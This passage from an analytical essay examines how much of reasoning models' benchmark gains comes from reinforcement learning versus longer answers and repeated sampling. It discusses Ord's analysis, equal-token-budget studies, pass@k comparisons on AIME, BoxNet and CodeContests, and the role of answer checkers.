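The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier divided the gain about evenly between RL and inference. They credited RL with all of the gain Sonnet 3.7 showed with its thinking mode off, but even then the model wrote about twice as much as Sonnet 3.6. Ord's method counts the benefit of that extra text as inference, which seems right.

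Ord considered two weaknesses in his analysis. Scores can't follow a straight line near 0% or 100%, which affects the AIME split most, but the RL boost was still much the smaller part with every S-curve he fitted. Also, if Anthropic had improved the base model before starting RL, some of the apparent RL boost would come from that improvement, which would strengthen his conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the split depends on which effect is counted first. Ord adds RL first, at the short length, and then lengthens the answers. If we lengthened Sonnet 3.6's answers first, and it gained nothing because it had never learned to use the extra length, RL would account for all 34 points on MATH rather than 6. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since a model without reasoning RL can still gain something from more tokens.

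The right order depends on the question. Ord's order is useful for working out who pays for the improvement, because a user who wants the full 34 points has to pay for the long answers every time. But the 6 points are misleading if we want to know whether Anthropic could have skipped RL and simply bought more inference, though Ord doesn't claim that it could have.

The comparison also covers the step from little or no reasoning RL to an initial amount, whereas the slope claim concerns each further tenfold increase. Ord called the effect of further RL an even more important question and noted that outsiders can't isolate it, because public models also include other improvements. His later comparison of o1 and o3 did show a sizeable gain at equal length, but it can't separate the effect of RL from those other improvements either.

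Epoch AI accepts that RL gains come largely with longer answers but argues that the added cost does not last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold over the eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given score generally falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models behind much of this trend. The savings come from better pretraining, distillation and software as well as from RL, so they don't show that RL itself needs fewer tokens.

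### What a limit on length leaves open

Several of the training runs in the table limited answer length. A limit restricts the gain from longer answers, but the average length can still rise. Answers grew longer within the limit during the largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, so some of its improvement may come from that. Tan and colleagues' largest base model improved even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so RL can help without very long reasoning. However, its answers could still have grown longer within that limit, for example from an average of 1,000 tokens to 3,000.

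The Berkeley runs can be used to estimate roughly how much longer answers could contribute. Their step and GPU-hour slopes imply that training answers became about 1.9 times as long with each tenfold increase in GPU-hours. On o1's inference curve, 1.9 times as much inference compute adds about 0.40 in log-odds. If that rate applied to the Berkeley model, longer answers would explain about half of the mathematics run's gain of 0.75 per tenfold increase and a little over a third of the mixed run's 1.1. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because the rate comes from a much stronger model and the lengths come from training. It suggests that length contributes a lot, though less than Ord found for Sonnet.

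In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), accuracy on competitive programming rises linearly with the logarithm of the average number of reasoning tokens across successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training). Longer answers could explain this rise, but each later checkpoint has also had more RL. The same line would appear if RL improved the reasoning and the extra length were a by-product. Telling these explanations apart would require making the early and late checkpoints write the same amount.

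### Models scored at equal token budgets

A few studies compare models at the same number of tokens. *L1* (2025) used RL to train models to keep to a length given in the prompt. At the same answer length, these models significantly outperformed their base counterparts. RL can therefore improve performance at a fixed length, at least when models are trained to keep to one.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) compared two training methods for looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing each token. The team trained one model with GRPO and another with a method that also rewards the internal passes, both with a 2,048-token limit. When they limited answers to 1,024 tokens, the second model still scored 78.4% on MATH-500, while the GRPO model's accuracy fell sharply. At 4,096 tokens the gap was much narrower. GRPO's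 gain depended on answer length, as Ord would expect, but the other method's gain depended on it much less.

*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It applied further RL to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already a reasoning model. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, every version with extra training scored below the original on all five benchmarks. I would not conclude much about RL in general from this, because some of the training had plainly gone wrong. One version used the entire token budget for every answer on every benchmark, both when the budget was 4,096 tokens and when it was 16,384. The measurements were also unstable. Another version got 73 of 240 AIME 2025 answers right in one round of testing and 58 in a second, and the team doesn't know why.

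In some runs, longer answers cannot explain the gains. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, even without a length penalty, RL often makes answers significantly shorter while preserving or improving accuracy, especially early in training. It also finds that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, but this is weaker evidence because models write more on hard problems and also get them wrong more often.

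Beyond some length, writing more also seems to stop helping a single answer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares RL-trained models that differ in how much they write, and finds that accuracy levels off or even falls as answers get longer. However, the model's most frequent answer to each problem is correct more often with longer reasoning, even though individual attempts vary more. A user who samples several answers and takes a vote can therefore still benefit from the extra length, but the longer answers and the additional samples both require more compute.

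Together, these experiments are evidence against a strong version of the length claim, that RL adds almost nothing when answers are equally long. They don't show how quickly scores rise with RL compute at a fixed length, because none of them varies RL compute over several orders of magnitude and scores each checkpoint at the same token budget. A company with its own checkpoints could run that test with little extra compute.

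### Repeated sampling in place of RL

A model can also use inference compute to make many separate attempts at a problem. If a base model with enough attempts solves everything that the RL-trained model solves, a company could in principle skip RL and run more attempts instead. Cheng and colleagues cite a well-known paper on this question, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025). It found that RL-trained models did better than base models with a few attempts per problem but worse with many.

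The Berkeley team tested this with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and found both outcomes. The next table compares their Qwen base model with the same model after RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a planning task where the model moves coloured boxes to their targets. The columns headed "base attempts to match" show how many attempts the base model would need to equal the RL-trained model's score in that row, interpolated between the measured budgets.

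| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, after RL | Base attempts to match | BoxNet, base | BoxNet, after RL | Base attempts to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 4 | 3.8% | 9.9% | 4 |
| 4 | 32.3% | 54.2% | 21 | 9.9% | 20.7% | 27 |
| 16 | 51.4% | 67.2% | 75 | 17.9% | 28.7% | 170 |
| 64 | 66.1% | 74.2% | 200 | 25.2% | 33.9% | 980 |
| 256 | 75.9% | 78.9% | 340 | 30.1% | 40.5% | More than 1,024 |
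| 1,024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 530 | 34.0% | 51.0% | More than 1,024 |

On both tests, the base model needed about four attempts to match one attempt after RL. On AIME, that multiple stayed at four or five for small numbers of attempts, then shrank as the number grew, and by 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead. On BoxNet, the multiple rose to about 15 at 64 attempts, and the base model didn't catch up at any larger number tested.

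The AIME pattern means that sampling can replace this amount of RL, provided that there is a way to pick out the right answer. Which option uses less compute depends on how many questions the model will be asked. The RL run generated about 1.6 million answers, and skipping it would mean three extra attempts on every question. If an answer takes as much compute in use as in training, the run saves as much compute as it used after about half a million questions. The real figure is higher, because RL also has to update the model and because the base model's answers were probably shorter, but it is still small for a product with millions of users.

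On BoxNet, repeated sampling from the base model is a poor substitute for RL at any budget. The clearest case is a problem that the team's other base model, Gemma, failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL and solved in 749 of 1,024 afterward. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%. Even at that rate, the base model would need about 450 attempts to have the same chance of success as one attempt after RL. On BoxNet as a whole, RL raised the share of problems Gemma solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 16% to 30%, but lowered its pass rate from 9.1% to 7.3%, so a training curve based on single attempts would have made the run look like a failure.

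### How solid the reversal is

The decline on AIME 2024, from 27 of 30 problems solved to 25, is much less certain than the gain on BoxNet. In 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once, while the RL-trained model solved neither. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about once in 1,024 attempts, and the base model may have solved one or both problems by luck. On AIME 2025, the number solved rose from 23 to 25 with the same RL-trained model. Cheng and colleagues report that neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.5 in each case).

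Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. The base model reached 100% on GPQA Diamond with 1,024 attempts, but each question has four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. A comparison of pass@k at large k needs questions that guessing can't solve, or a check of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets out what a convincing reversal would require. It recommends spending compute on more problems once the number of attempts covers the range of interest, using error bands that hold for the whole curve at once, and reporting how many answers hit the token limit. A model that writes longer answers has more of them cut off, which can look like a loss of ability. The Berkeley team set the limit at 16,384 tokens in these tests, so the limit could have affected the RL-trained models more than the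 base models.

Some losses are real, though. On CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, the base model solved 22 problems that the model trained on mathematics and code never solved, while the trained model solved 12 that the base model never did. The base model solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, so its success was not due to chance. Every program the trained model wrote for that problem was too slow.

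The team's analysis of solution methods suggests why both outcomes occur. Across 240 questions, the base model used an average of 3.24 different methods in up to 16 attempts, and the model trained on mathematics used 2.66. If RL removes the method that a problem needs, extra attempts won't help. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that the base model hadn't used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Since 16 attempts is a small sample, the base model may well use most of these methods, but rarely. The score at 1,024 attempts is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in 1,024 tries, and RL can make such rare successes more or less frequent.

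Agents work through a task in several rounds of action and feedback, so extra compute at inference can go to more rounds instead of more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of each. In one category of tasks, extra rounds helped more than extra attempts when the model had few of either. This held over a wider range of budgets for the RL-trained model than for the base model. The training took about 55 hours on a single GPU, so the result is only suggestive, but it agrees with Ord's view that RL makes longer work worthwhile.

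### Picking the right answer

Researchers can pick out one right answer among 1,024 attempts because they have the answer key. Users don't, and unless they can recognise the right answer some other way, 1,024 attempts are no better than one. A good set of tests for a program comes close to an answer key, as does software that checks formal proofs. Users can also easily check a BoxNet plan by carrying out the moves, but they have no such test for an ordinary mathematics question.

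Voting is the usual replacement, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. It could not recover an answer that the base model finds three times in 1,024. A learned scoring function can do better, as it did for o1 on AIME. But the scorer also needs training and makes mistakes, so the base model's 90% on AIME is an upper limit on what a user could get by sampling from it.

Repeated sampling is useful when a checker can pick out the correct answers, and RL needs the same checker during training. After RL, the model can give better first answers even to questions that nobody can check, which repeated sampling from the base model can't do. This limits how far extra inference can replace RL, even on AIME, where the base model solves as many problems given enough samples.
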